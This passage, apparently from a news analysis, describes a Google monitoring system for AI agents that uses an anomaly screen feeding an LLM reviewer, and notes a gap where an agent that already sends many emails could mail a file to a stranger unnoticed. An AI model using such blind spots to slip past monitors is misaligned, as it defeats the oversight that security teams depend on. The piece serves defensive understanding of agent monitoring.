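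The first pass selects which sessions go to the language model in the second layer. It screens for unusual activity, whereas Anthropic's first stage screens for danger. If an assistant that had never sent an email suddenly mailed an invoice file to a stranger, that would stand out. But if the assistant already sent a hundred emails a day, one more might look normal, and the session might never reach the second layer.

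Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, and goes to the console where a company's security team handles its other alerts. The agent may already have acted by the time a finding arrives, so the system is better suited to investigation than prevention. To use it, a company also has to store logs of the agent's prompts and responses, and some of that text is confidential.

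Pogorelec gives no recall or false positive rate for the system. Google plans to let customers define in plain language what counts as an anomaly in their business, and check the accuracy of those definitions on past traffic. That would show a company how often a new rule flags its ordinary work. To measure how many attacks the rule catches, the company would also need past traffic containing known attacks.
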